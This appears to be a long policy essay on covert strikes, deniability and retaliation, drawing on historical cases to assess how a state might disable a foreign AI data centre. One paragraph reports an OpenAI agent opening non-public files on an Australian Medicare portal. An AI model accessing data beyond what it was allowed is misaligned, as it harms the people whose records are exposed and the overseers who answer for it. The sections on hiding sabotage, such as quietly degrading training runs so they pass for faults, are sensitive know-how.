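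Syria did not retaliate for Israel's air strike on its reactor, and by February 2008 it was holding indirect peace talks with Israel through Turkey. In April American officials ended most of the secrecy by briefing Congress about the reactor, but Syria still did not retaliate. In August snipers shot dead General Mohammed Suleiman, one of the few senior Syrians thought to have known about the reactor. Makovsky's sources attributed the killing to Israel, which did not acknowledge it. Damascus stayed silent when Israel admitted the air strike in March 2018, as the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* observed.

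Syria did not retaliate after either disclosure, but neither was a hard test of its restraint. By April 2008, seven months had passed since the strike, and retaliating would have meant admitting that the government had lied. By 2018, Syria had been at civil war for seven years, during which Israel had already bombed it well over 100 times.

Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA in 2007, later told Ynet that Israel's intelligence chief had been right to expect restraint from Assad and that the CIA's analysts had been wrong. The analysts had predicted that Assad would go to war if the United States bombed the reactor. But the actual strike was Israeli and unclaimed, so nobody knows whether their forecast was wrong or whether the silence changed the outcome.

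Syria was also weak. According to Israel, it fired no air-defence missiles that night, and it had stayed out of the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Syria's Lebanese ally, the year before. Assad might well have chosen not to retaliate even if Olmert had publicly announced the raid.

### Iraq after Osirak, 1981

Israeli jets had attacked a reactor before, destroying the French-built Osirak near Baghdad on 7 June 1981 and killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government announced that raid the next day. Comparing the two raids, The Jerusalem Post credits Olmert's secrecy with averting a war, but Begin's announcement didn't lead to war with Iraq either.

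Iraq publicly accused Israel. This was easy because Israel had openly acknowledged the raid, so Iraq did not need to prove who was responsible. Iraq's foreign minister sent the UN a telegram on 8 June, cited in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council adopted that resolution unanimously within twelve days of the raid and condemned Israel for violating the UN Charter. The General Assembly later also condemned the attack and recommended sanctions, according to the United Nations University's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024).

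Iraq did not retaliate with force. It had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and could hardly take on another enemy. It fired about 40 missiles at Israel in early 1991, but by then it was fighting an American-led coalition over Kuwait and hoped to split the coalition by drawing Israel into the war.

After a raid on Iraq's nuclear programme, Saddam Hussein secretly set up a formal weapons programme, according to USC Dornsife's summary of a 2011 article by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi nuclear programme scientists. Before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized". She concluded that the raid had triggered a programme "where one did not previously exist".

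Silence from Begin probably would not have stopped Saddam from pursuing nuclear weapons. Saddam would still have lost his reactor and learned that Israel could reach it, though public humiliation may have added to his determination. Syria is not known to have started a second weapons programme after al-Kibar, but international inspectors were already asking questions, and by 2011 the country was in a civil war.

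Iraq's nuclear programme was harder to see after the strike on Osirak, which should worry a state considering similar action. A host that lost a data centre might build the next one underground, on a military base, and tell no foreign company about it. A government that acted because it feared what the first data centre was running would then find it harder to learn what its replacement was running.

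### Iran after sabotage at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Stuxnet, a malicious program, changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. By the time security researchers found it in 2010, it had probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

Iran's account changed as outsiders learned more. At first its engineers may not have realised they were under attack. In November 2010, after foreign experts had begun to work out what Stuxnet was for, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemies had used software to cause problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, and said Iran had fixed them. In June 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. Neither government has formally acknowledged doing so.

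Iran did not treat Stuxnet as grounds for war. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024) that many people argue it was a use of force, but that no state has asserted this. The label matters because the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. By not making that claim, Iran passed up a legal case for striking back and a public reason to do so. Corn and Jensen also think that the United States could sabotage China's AI development by corrupting its training data without this legally counting as a use of force. That argument would be harder to apply to a cyber operation that physically wrecked a data centre, as Stuxnet wrecked the centrifuges.

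Iran seems to have responded to Stuxnet with its own cyber operations. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped about 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*. Starting that September, floods of internet traffic repeatedly knocked the websites of large American banks offline. US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks in 2016. Many observers have taken both campaigns as retaliation for Stuxnet, and both began within a few months of Sanger's report.

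But Iran had other grievances. In April 2012 a data-wiping program similar to Shamoon had struck Iran's own oil industry, and an American intelligence document that later leaked linked that attack to Shamoon. New European sanctions on Iranian oil took effect in July. Iran never claimed either campaign, so it never explained their purpose. When both an attack and the apparent response are deniable, outsiders can't be sure that the second was retaliation for the first.

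In November 2016 a new version of Shamoon hit six Saudi institutions, including the civil aviation authority. RANE's *Iran Takes Its Grievances Online* (2016) linked the attack to Iran and described it as a warning to the Gulf monarchies. Saudi Arabia said the attack had come from abroad but did not say who was behind it, according to the Federal Times' *Iran's cyber strategy*. Like Iran in 2010, it admitted the damage and left itself free to decide how to respond. These exchanges went on for years without turning into open fighting, but they spread to companies and countries that had no part in the original Stuxnet sabotage, including Saudi Arabia, which was close to the United States.

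In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. Iran's top security body announced that it knew the cause but would not reveal it yet, for security reasons. In August, about seven weeks after the explosion, a spokesman for Iran's nuclear agency called it sabotage without saying who was responsible.

Iran responded faster after the next attack. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power to its underground centrifuges. The next day Iran's foreign minister accused Israel and promised revenge, and on 13 April Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, up from 20. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and reaching 60 takes most of the work needed to get there. Israel did not officially claim the attack, but Israeli media credited Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, so the attack was at most nominally covert.

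President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision to enrich uranium to 60 per cent as a response to the sabotage, but the explosion probably influenced the timing more than the policy itself. Iran had been raising enrichment for some time, partly because of a law its parliament passed in December 2020 after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. It was also negotiating in Vienna over the return of the 2015 nuclear deal, and a stock of more highly enriched uranium gave it something to bargain with.

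Iran did not openly attack Israel or the United States with its armed forces in response to Stuxnet or either explosion. Cyberattacks in the Middle East seldom provoke overt military responses, according to the Lieber Institute's *Firewalls and Fault Lines*. But Iran did respond in other ways, some late, some against other countries and some through its nuclear programme. Anyone who counted only air strikes and missiles in the following months would have judged each operation a success.

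Natanz also allows a rough comparison between quiet and open attacks on the same plant. In June 2025 Israel bombed it openly, and Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities within a day. This response differed sharply from those in 2010 and 2021, but not all of the difference is due to Israel's openness. The bombing was part of a campaign that struck targets across the country and killed senior commanders and scientists, which Iran would have had trouble ignoring even if Israel had said nothing.

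### Pakistan after India's announced strikes

An attacker's announcement doesn't oblige the target to agree that anything happened. India and Pakistan provided two tests of this in Kashmir and beyond.

In September 2016 gunmen killed 19 Indian soldiers at an army base in Uri, near the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Eleven days later the Indian army announced that its troops had carried out "surgical strikes" on militants gathered along that line. Pakistan denied that any such raid had taken place, which meant it had no raid to avenge. It said there had only been firing across the line, which had killed two of its soldiers, and it took journalists to the area to show them how quiet it was.

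The denial suited both governments. Indian leaders could tell their voters that they had punished Pakistan, and Pakistani leaders could tell theirs that India was boasting. India also made the denial easier to maintain by saying that it planned no further operations and by publishing no footage at the time. Others had little to photograph, because the raid was small and took place at night in a military zone that civilians could not easily visit. The quiet that followed was only relative, as artillery and small-arms fire across the line increased over the following months.

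In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. On 26 February Indian jets bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot. Balakot is in Pakistan proper, where Indian aircraft had not struck since the 1971 war. Pakistan's military spokesman reported the incursion that morning, before India's official statement. He said the jets had released their bombs in haste and hit nothing. India claimed to have killed a large number of militants, but commercial satellite images published the following week showed the buildings still standing.

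Pakistan's claim that Indian jets had hit only trees was almost the same as the story Syria told in 2007, and independent evidence supported Pakistan's version much better. Pakistan still retaliated the next day. It could deny the damage but not the border crossing, which it had announced itself, and the incursion was an affront even if the jets hit nothing important. India was also celebrating the strike in public a few weeks before a general election, whereas Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had not publicly celebrated the strike on Syria.

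The denial may still have limited what Pakistan did. Because it said nobody had died, it could respond with airstrikes that killed no one. Its aircraft bombed open ground near military sites in Indian-administered Kashmir, and it said they had missed on purpose. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian plane and captured the pilot, whom it released two days later. India said it had also shot down a Pakistani jet, which Pakistan denied. Each public had a victory to celebrate, and the crisis subsided. Luck helped too, since a dead pilot or a badly aimed bomb could easily have led to further retaliation.

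By May 2025, Pakistan had little left to gain from denial. India announced missile strikes on nine sites after another massacre in Kashmir, and Pakistan reported civilian deaths. The two countries fought with missiles and drones for four days. Over the three crises, Pakistan denied less and retaliated more each time. The Indian attacks also got bigger each time, which could explain the pattern by itself.

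A state that announced a takedown could still let the host government save face if it claimed only a vague success and didn't dispute the host's reply that backup systems had taken over within minutes. It would have to withhold proof, which is hard when critics at home are asking whether the operation worked. Even then, the host's denial wouldn't last long if customers could see that the service was down.

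### Comparing the cases

| Case | Target | Who knew at the time | Who admitted what | What followed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Reactor near Baghdad | Everyone, within a day | Israel claimed it; Iraq accused Israel | UN condemnation in 12 days; secret weapons programme later |
| al-Kibar, 2007 | Reactor in the Syrian desert | A few governments; the public learned in stages | Israel silent until 2018; Syria admitted a raid but no reactor | No known retaliation |
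| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz | At first only the attackers | Attackers silent; Iran admitted limited damage | Probable Iranian cyberattacks from 2012 |
| Line of Control, 2016 | Militants in Kashmir | Both governments | India claimed a raid; Pakistan denied it | More firing across the line over several months |
| Balakot, 2019 | Alleged militant camp | Everyone, within hours | India claimed it; Pakistan admitted the incursion but no damage | Air strikes the next day |
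| Natanz, 2021 | Power supply for centrifuges | Iran within a day; the press soon after | Israel made no official claim; Iran accused it | Enrichment to 60 per cent within a week |

The target openly used armed force in return in one of the three claimed cases and in none of the three unclaimed ones. This weakly suggests that secrecy helps prevent open retaliation, but there are far too few cases to be confident, and the targets differed in ways unrelated to what the attacker said. Iraq was already at war. Syria was weak and had broken its promises to the inspectors. Pakistan, which did retaliate, had nuclear weapons and an air force that could hit back. In the earlier inequality, the expected cost of a conflict, *C*, was much higher for Assad than for Pakistan's generals.

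The attackers' reasons for choosing secrecy also distort how well it seems to prevent retaliation. Olmert kept quiet after his advisers told him that Assad would probably take the chance to deny everything, and cases like this make secrecy look more effective than it is. But if states choose secrecy when they most fear retaliation, as Carson's theory suggests, it will look less effective than it is, much as a drug looks bad if doctors give it only to their sickest patients. We can't tell from these cases which effect is larger.

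The known cases also exclude operations that stayed secret, which can distort estimates of how often governments retaliate. Suppose, with invented figures, that states carried out 40 quiet acts of sabotage. Twenty came to light, and 8 of those led to retaliation. A researcher would calculate a retaliation rate of 40 per cent. If none of the 20 hidden acts drew a response, the true rate would be 20 per cent. If the targets of 6 hidden acts had retaliated in secret, it would be 14 in 40, or 35 per cent. The strike on Al-Kibar would have been one of the missing cases if nobody in Jerusalem or Washington had talked.

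Leaders' accounts of their reasons are more useful than a count, but most come from the attackers. Israeli officials have explained at length why they thought silence would restrain Assad, and they regard his restraint as proof they were right. Makovsky had no comparable access to the people around Assad. Without records from Damascus, nobody can tell whether Assad held back because he could deny having a reactor or because he knew he would lose a war.

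## How secrecy fails or makes matters worse

Israel's silence about its attack on Syria's al-Kibar reactor ended gradually, and by the time American officials described the reactor to Congress, Syria had little reason to respond. In 1960, an American cover story about a spy plane collapsed after two days, just before a summit. Even if the secret is kept, the target may blame the wrong country or mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. If the target keeps quiet, the attacker may strike again.

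### The U-2 affair

From July 1956 the CIA flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union at about 70,000 feet. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and the KGB captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were due to meet in Paris two weeks later.

Khrushchev announced on 5 May that his forces had shot down an American plane, but didn't mention that he had the pilot. The State Department suggested it was a weather research plane belonging to NASA, the civilian space agency. It said the pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen and might have passed out and drifted over the border. To support the story, NASA showed reporters a U-2 with made-up NASA markings, according to *U-2 Spy Planes* (Reade, 2011). On 6 May a State Department spokesman said there had never been a deliberate attempt to violate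 Soviet airspace.

The next day Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed, and displayed photographs of Soviet airfields taken from the plane. He had held this back "to see what the Americans would invent", according to CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960). The State Department then admitted that a U-2 had probably been spying over Soviet territory, but claimed that nobody in Washington had authorised the flight.

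That story also lasted two days. On 9 May Secretary of State Christian Herter said that the president had ordered the surveillance programme but not specific missions. This was also untrue, as Eisenhower had personally approved each flight, according to the Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*. On 11 May Eisenhower took full responsibility and called such spying "a distasteful but vital necessity".

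In Paris on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded that the United States condemn the flights, promise to end them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower replied that the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he refused to apologise. The summit collapsed, and Khrushchev withdrew his invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union in June.

### Was the lie worse than the admission?

Khrushchev might have been content with the propaganda victory the lie gave him. On 6 May the head of the Soviet air force, Konstantin Vershinin, was still cheerfully planning a tour of American air bases, according to TIME's *RUSSIA*. He called it off on 13 May, six days after Khrushchev exposed the lie and two days after Eisenhower's admission. The CIA's *World Reaction to Summit Breakdown* (1960) describes Soviet propaganda as "cautious and restrained" in the first week and sharper after 11 May. An exhibition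 of the wreckage also opened in Moscow on 11 May, so the timing doesn't prove that Eisenhower's admission caused the change.

The Soviet government's formal protest is better evidence. In a note of 10 May, reprinted in *United States Intelligence Flights Over the Soviet Union* (1993), the government ridiculed the weather story but called Washington's approval of the flights "the main point". It also refused to believe the State Department's claim that the flight was unauthorised, because the department had defended spying in the same announcement.

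The Office of the Historian holds that Khrushchev would have gone ahead with the summit if Eisenhower had denied knowing about the flights and the United States had apologised. Washington at first denied authorising the flight, but Eisenhower then defended the flights as his own policy. His admission turned a public embarrassment into a challenge that Khrushchev could not ignore without seeming to accept an American right to spy.

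Eisenhower had another option, because Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had offered to resign and say that the flight was his own responsibility, as an American diplomat recalled in ADST's *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015). This would have been another lie, but Khrushchev had reason to accept it.

None of this may have mattered if Khrushchev came to Paris to wreck the meeting, as Eisenhower believed. TIME's *FOREIGN RELATIONS* likewise concluded that he meant to walk out whatever happened. If he had such a plan, he apparently didn't tell TASS, the Soviet news agency. Three hours after he spoke, it told regional newspapers not to print the summit reports it had sent them earlier that day. Charles Bohlen, an American adviser in the room, thought Khrushchev seemed ill at ease and recalled him saying that the incident deeply involved Soviet internal politics. This suggests that Khrushchev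 was reacting to pressure more than carrying out an old plan, though Bohlen could only guess.

If the administration had made the same defiant admission on 5 May, it would probably have caused the same crisis six days earlier. Expressing regret or saying nothing might have worked better. The lie did most of its damage in domestic politics and in relations with Norway. Democrats attacked the administration's handling of the affair, and a Senate committee criticised it. Norway protested and tightened its rules on allied reconnaissance flights.

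The Soviet response was mostly diplomatic, although the defence minister said he had ordered rocket strikes on the base of any plane that intruded again. On 20 May Khrushchev promised not to aggravate the international situation. But a spy flight destroys nothing, and a government caught lying about a wrecked data centre might face a harsher response than a cancelled summit.

### Exposure without an admission

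If admitting an operation does more harm than its exposure, a state might do best to admit nothing, even after everyone knows about it. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that states have long done this, and that many covert operations were covert in name only, or "implausibly deniable" in their words. President Nasser of Egypt, for example, knew enough about Britain's secret war against his forces in Yemen to send a Christmas card to the people running it.

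In the 1960s, British officials distinguished between "untraceable" and "deniable" operations. An operation was untraceable if nobody could prove Britain's involvement. It was deniable if there might be decent evidence of British involvement, but ministers judged that they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. The U-2 flights were deniable in this sense while the Soviet government had only radar tracks as evidence, but not after it obtained a pilot, a camera and a confession.

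The weather story failed partly because it was so detailed. Washington had supplied a purpose, a route and a medical explanation, and Khrushchev had a witness who could contradict all of them. A state that disables a data centre won't know what evidence the host has collected. Silence, or a refusal to confirm or deny, gives the host much less to disprove than an invented story about a faulty software update. But silence may calm people less than a flat denial, which was a hypothesis in the tanker experiment.

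Modern media make exposure more likely. *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2018) examined declassified American interventions against foreign governments during the Cold War. Leaders were less likely to choose covert action where the target country had dense communications networks, and this held for five different measures of those networks. A country with a large AI data centre will almost certainly have dense networks. Because the study examined leaders' choices, it shows that they feared exposure, but not how often exposure happened.

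Audiences can also work out who was responsible from circumstantial evidence, without any leak, as Joseph and Malis (2025) point out in *Cover Stories*. Their model suggests that a government could hide its role by also taking a public action that doesn't work, so that people credit the result to that action. They illustrate this with the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala. A state that wanted to hide a takedown might loudly threaten sanctions first, hoping the public would take the shutdown for a concession. But the host's leaders would know they had conceded nothing, and the threat would make the acting state the obvious suspect.

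Russia now cares less about whether its covert operations are exposed. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that better attribution has strengthened NATO's collective response to Russian operations, and that Moscow has responded by exploiting the ambiguity of attacks that others can trace but that it doesn't acknowledge. A government that expects others to distrust it can do this, but one that wanted the host to believe it had acted only to stop a dangerous AI system would lose more if the host caught it lying.

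A late disclosure can be awkward even when nobody has lied and the parties are friendly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. A prompt warning might not have prevented the hearing, but the delay of about three months gave politicians something else to question. The case involved a private company's AI agent, not another state, so it offers no evidence about retaliation.

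Most takedowns will probably be exposed to some degree, within weeks if there is wreckage or the operator talks. Whether exposure does serious harm depends more on what the acting state has said in the meantime, which it can at least control.

### Blaming the wrong country

A host that can't tell who disabled its data centre may blame a country it already distrusts. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

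Nobody had tried to frame Iraq in that case, but attackers do sometimes plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their software look like North Korean work. American and British authorities later blamed Russian military intelligence.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models a defender that several states might attack. The defender sees only a noisy signal of what happened, so it may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or suspect the wrong state. It then decides whether to retaliate and against whom, and it wants to hit only the guilty party.

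Suppose two potential attackers, a usual suspect and an outsider, are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. The suspect takes 60 per cent of its opportunities and the outsider takes 20 per cent. If an attack leaves traces that fit both equally well, the defender should put the probability that the suspect did it at 75 per cent, because 60 is three-quarters of 60 plus 20. If the suspect becomes more aggressive and takes 80 per cent of its opportunities, the probability that it is guilty rises to 80 per cent, and the probability that the outsider is guilty falls from 25 to 20 per cent.

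Although the outsider hasn't changed its behaviour, it is now safer and can attack more often. Those extra attacks make the suspect look a little less guilty, so it can attack more too. Baliga and his co-authors call this a strategic complementarity, meaning that each attacker's aggression gives cover to the others. If one government announced that it was prepared to disable dangerous AI systems abroad, it would become the usual suspect whenever a data centre failed, and a commercial rival or hostile neighbour could sabotage one and expect that government to be blamed.

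Retaliating on weak evidence doesn't solve this. In simplified form, a state attacks if

$$g > c\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where *g* is its gain from attacking, *c* is the harm it would suffer from retaliation, *p₁* is the chance of suffering that retaliation if it attacks, and *p₀* is the chance if it doesn't. Let *c* be 10 and *p₁* be 60 per cent. If the defender never punishes an innocent state, *p₀* is zero, and only an attack worth more than 6 is worthwhile. But if the defender is so nervous that it has a 30 per cent chance of striking its usual suspect when nothing has happened except a cooling fault, the bar drops to 3. The suspect has less reason to behave, because good behaviour protects it less.

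For this reason, the model's defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation plan, but it shouldn't promise to retaliate more after every signal. Better detection can also backfire. If a host learns to recognise more outages as attacks but can't tell who caused them, those cases make it less sure of each suspect's guilt, and it may retaliate less often against any of them.

The outsider in the example escapes punishment because it is never the most likely culprit. The model leaves out attackers who want to start a fight between two other countries. A host that retaliates on weak evidence would be especially tempting to them, since a few planted clues could be enough to provoke it.

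Rumours can lead people to blame the wrong state even without a false clue. Cormac and Aldrich mention a widespread belief in occupied Iraq that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment and ship it to Israel. They expect unacknowledged operations to make such suspicions worse. A state with a history of covert action could therefore be blamed for other people's sabotage as well as its own.

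A wrong accusation seems quite likely after a cyber takedown, at least in the first few days. Armed retaliation against the wrong country is much less likely, because a government that isn't sure can wait. In the surveys, doubt also reduced support for retaliation, though less so when the suspect was a rival. The main worry is a host that already expects an attack from one particular country and then has an outage that seems to confirm it.

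### Mistaking a takedown for a wider attack

A host might identify the attacker correctly and still misunderstand what it wants. Governments have sometimes had to consider whether an unexplained failure was the start of a war. On 24 November 1961 the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, then found that its lines to the North American air defence command were also dead. A Soviet attack would have explained both failures, and the command put its bomber crews on alert. Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that an American bomber near Thule reported that the base was intact. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

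No one started a war, partly because the Americans could check on Thule by another route. A host that lost a data centre could similarly look for other outages, troop movements or missile preparations. But if the data centre supported military communications or intelligence analysis, the outage might make those checks harder.

How the host reacts to an unexplained outage depends largely on how likely its leaders already think an attack is. In a calm month, they might put the chance of a major attack at 1 in 1,000. If they think such an outage is ten times as likely during a major attack as otherwise, it raises their estimate to about 1 in 100, which justifies a phone call and some extra guards. In a crisis, they might start at 1 in 10. The same outage would then raise their estimate to slightly more than half, and some of their generals would want to act before losing anything else.

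The attacker may overlook how the target will see its actions because it knows its own aims are limited. Eisenhower realised that the United States would consider a similar Soviet flight over its territory an attack, according to American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He approved the first U-2 mission anyway, because CIA officials insisted that it couldn't yet cause a confrontation. His own view of such a flight was a fair guide to Moscow's, but he set it aside because he expected the mission to go unnoticed.

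An attacker also can't assume that the target will understand the purpose of an operation. When British special forces raided Indonesian positions in the mid-1960s, the intended warning didn't get through because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor. Cormac and Aldrich conclude that covert action conveys a message only if the target can see and understand it. After a takedown, secrecy inside the host government might be the obstacle. If only a few officials knew that the AI system had been behaving dangerously, the generals would see an attack with no apparent purpose, and one of the few explanations left to them would be that war was coming.

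This is probably the least likely of these failures in peacetime, because a single outage is weak evidence of a war, but it could also be the worst. An acting state would have to consider the timing carefully, though in an AI emergency it might not be able to choose when to act.

### Attacks that continue until the target answers

Soviet radar picked up the U-2 flights long before 1960. Evan Andrews, writing for the History Channel, counts 23 earlier overflights and notes that Khrushchev complained about them through diplomatic channels. He didn't complain publicly. The Office of the Historian explains that while his forces couldn't shoot the planes down, publicity would only have drawn attention to that weakness. By his own later account, he meant to raise the flights with Eisenhower at Camp David in September 1959 but decided against it.

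The silence was a form of tacit collusion that ended badly. It spared both governments a crisis for almost four years, but it also made further flights look safe. In his statement of 9 May, Herter even used it against Moscow, asking why the Soviet leaders were complaining now about something they had apparently known of all along. The Soviet government, by contrast, complained on 10 May that it had warned Washington more than once and that the American replies had been a mere formality.

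Sukin and Hedgecock argue that if the target of a deniable attack backs down, the attacker may conclude that it has "free rein" as long as it stays below a certain level of violence. If the target responds in kind, it does the attacker little harm, because this sort of conflict takes few resources. That leaves escalation, which looks disproportionate to audiences at home and abroad but could persuade the attacker to stop. They cite the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, which followed a series of attacks on US forces by militias that Iran backed.

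The pattern fits the earlier inequality, in which a leader retaliates if *D + A > C*. Secrecy keeps *A*, the domestic cost of visible inaction, close to zero. But *D*, the deterrent value of responding, grows with each unanswered attack, because the leader has more reason to expect another. In the earlier example, *D* was 4 and *C* was 7. If every further attack adds 1 to *D*, the leader will hold back four times and strike after the fifth attack, even if no journalist knows about any of them. The response will look far out of proportion to outsiders who know only about the last attack.

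An attacker can also make each step so small that none seems worth a fight, which Thomas Schelling called salami slicing. This works until the attacker misjudges how much the target will tolerate. Neither side can be sure where that limit is, and the target may find out only when the attacker reaches it.

Some targets never retaliate. Syria kept quiet after Israel bombed al-Kibar, and Israel bombed the country many more times during the civil war without provoking a major response. When a host is that weak, repeated attacks may lead only to more attacks. A stronger host may be silent because it is preparing to respond, as the Soviet Union was when it developed a missile that could reach 70,000 feet.

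A takedown of an AI system seems more likely to be repeated than many other covert attacks, because the operator could restore the system from a backup or move it to another building. The acting state would still think the system dangerous and would have the same reason to disable it again. It might see the second operation as finishing the first, but the host would see a country that repeatedly attacks its data centres.

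## How visible and how provocative a data-centre takedown would be

Few people knew about the reactor that Israel bombed in Syria, and it had no customers. Assad could tell Syrians that the planes had hit an unused building because hardly anyone could contradict him. A large AI data centre has engineers, investors and neighbours, and it may run software for thousands of companies. A host government might need a similar story after a takedown if its public cared enough, but whether it could tell one would depend on who noticed the damage.

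### What different observers would notice

The least visible attack would be to slowly degrade a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model. Customers would notice nothing because they use finished models, and the building would look the same in satellite images. Investors might hear months later that the new model was late or disappointing, which also happens without sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects, points out that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Hardware also fails often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model, nearly eight a day.

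The operator's own engineers are harder to fool. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training. They could plausibly notice interference long before the run ended and go back to a copy saved before the damage. But working out that a foreign state was to blame would be harder.

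A sudden outage sets off the operator's alarms at once. If the site serves outside customers, they notice within minutes and ask what happened. Most people would suspect an ordinary fault first, and that explanation might hold for days or weeks. A site that only trains models for its owner could go offline without any customer finding out.

A loss of power also involves the electricity company and perhaps the whole neighbourhood. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power, and demand on the grid suddenly fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts. Nobody had attacked them, so a power failure is a believable accident. But the grid's operators would almost certainly notice a drop that large, and they have their own reasons to investigate.

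American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that attacks on AI data centres and trouble on the grid can cause disruptions that spread through connected infrastructure. If patients died because a hospital lost power, the host's public would probably be much angrier than if nobody had died, as survey respondents were when a cyberattack killed people. A power cut could therefore be easier to deny than a missile strike and still cause as much outrage.

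Almost everyone would notice a physical strike on a data centre. Neighbours would film the smoke, and commercial satellites would photograph the wreckage. The operator might call the explosion an accident for a few hours, and the attacker could still deny responsibility. But the host country could not easily claim that nothing had happened.

The entries below are estimates based on how such sites work.

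| Kind of takedown | Operator | Cloud customers | Investors | Neighbours and grid | Satellite observers | Could it pass for a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded training run | Odd results within days or weeks | Nothing | A late or weak model | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, perhaps permanently |
| Sudden outage | Alarms at once | Failed services, if the site has outside customers | News within hours, if the outage is large | A drop in power demand | Little, perhaps less heat | Yes, for days or weeks |
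| Loss of power | Alarms at once | Failed services, unless backup power holds | News within hours, if the outage is large | Generators starting, perhaps dark homes | Perhaps a darker, cooler site | Yes, until the electricity company investigates |
| Physical strike | Damage, perhaps casualties | Long disruption | News at once | Explosion and smoke | Wreckage | Hardly |

The methods that are easiest to hide also tend to be slow or easy to undo. Degrading a training run, for example, does little about an AI system that is already running. A state acting in an emergency would probably have to use a method that people notice.

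### Owners, customers and duties to disclose

Governments ran the reactors and centrifuges in the earlier cases, so they could largely decide what their publics heard, but private companies own most large AI data centres. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a cyberattack publicly within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure for national security or public safety, but a foreign host government can't. The rule wouldn't apply while the company still mistook the attack for an equipment fault, such as a broken cooling pump.

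The European Union's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to warn national authorities within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. The government therefore learns of the incident quickly but the public may not, which helps a host government that wants time to consider its response.

Companies sometimes want to hide an attack too. A cloud provider that admits a foreign intelligence service got into its systems may lose customers, so it might blame a cooling failure instead. The operator and the host government could keep the same secret for different reasons. But customers in other countries would want an explanation for their losses, and some would hire investigators.

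Disabling a foreign-owned data centre would injure the owner's home state as well as the host. If the target were an American-owned data centre in the Gulf, the United States could retaliate much more forcefully than a small Gulf monarchy could, and tacit collusion would need both governments to stay quiet. A takedown is easier if the acting state is also the owner's home state, because the company might cooperate by switching off its own machines. The host might still object if it learned who had asked for the shutdown.

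### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The best-documented attack on data centres so far was part of a larger war. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

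Early on 1 March drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. The Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the strikes disabled two. Several large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions, so even residents far from the strikes noticed the attack through their phones.

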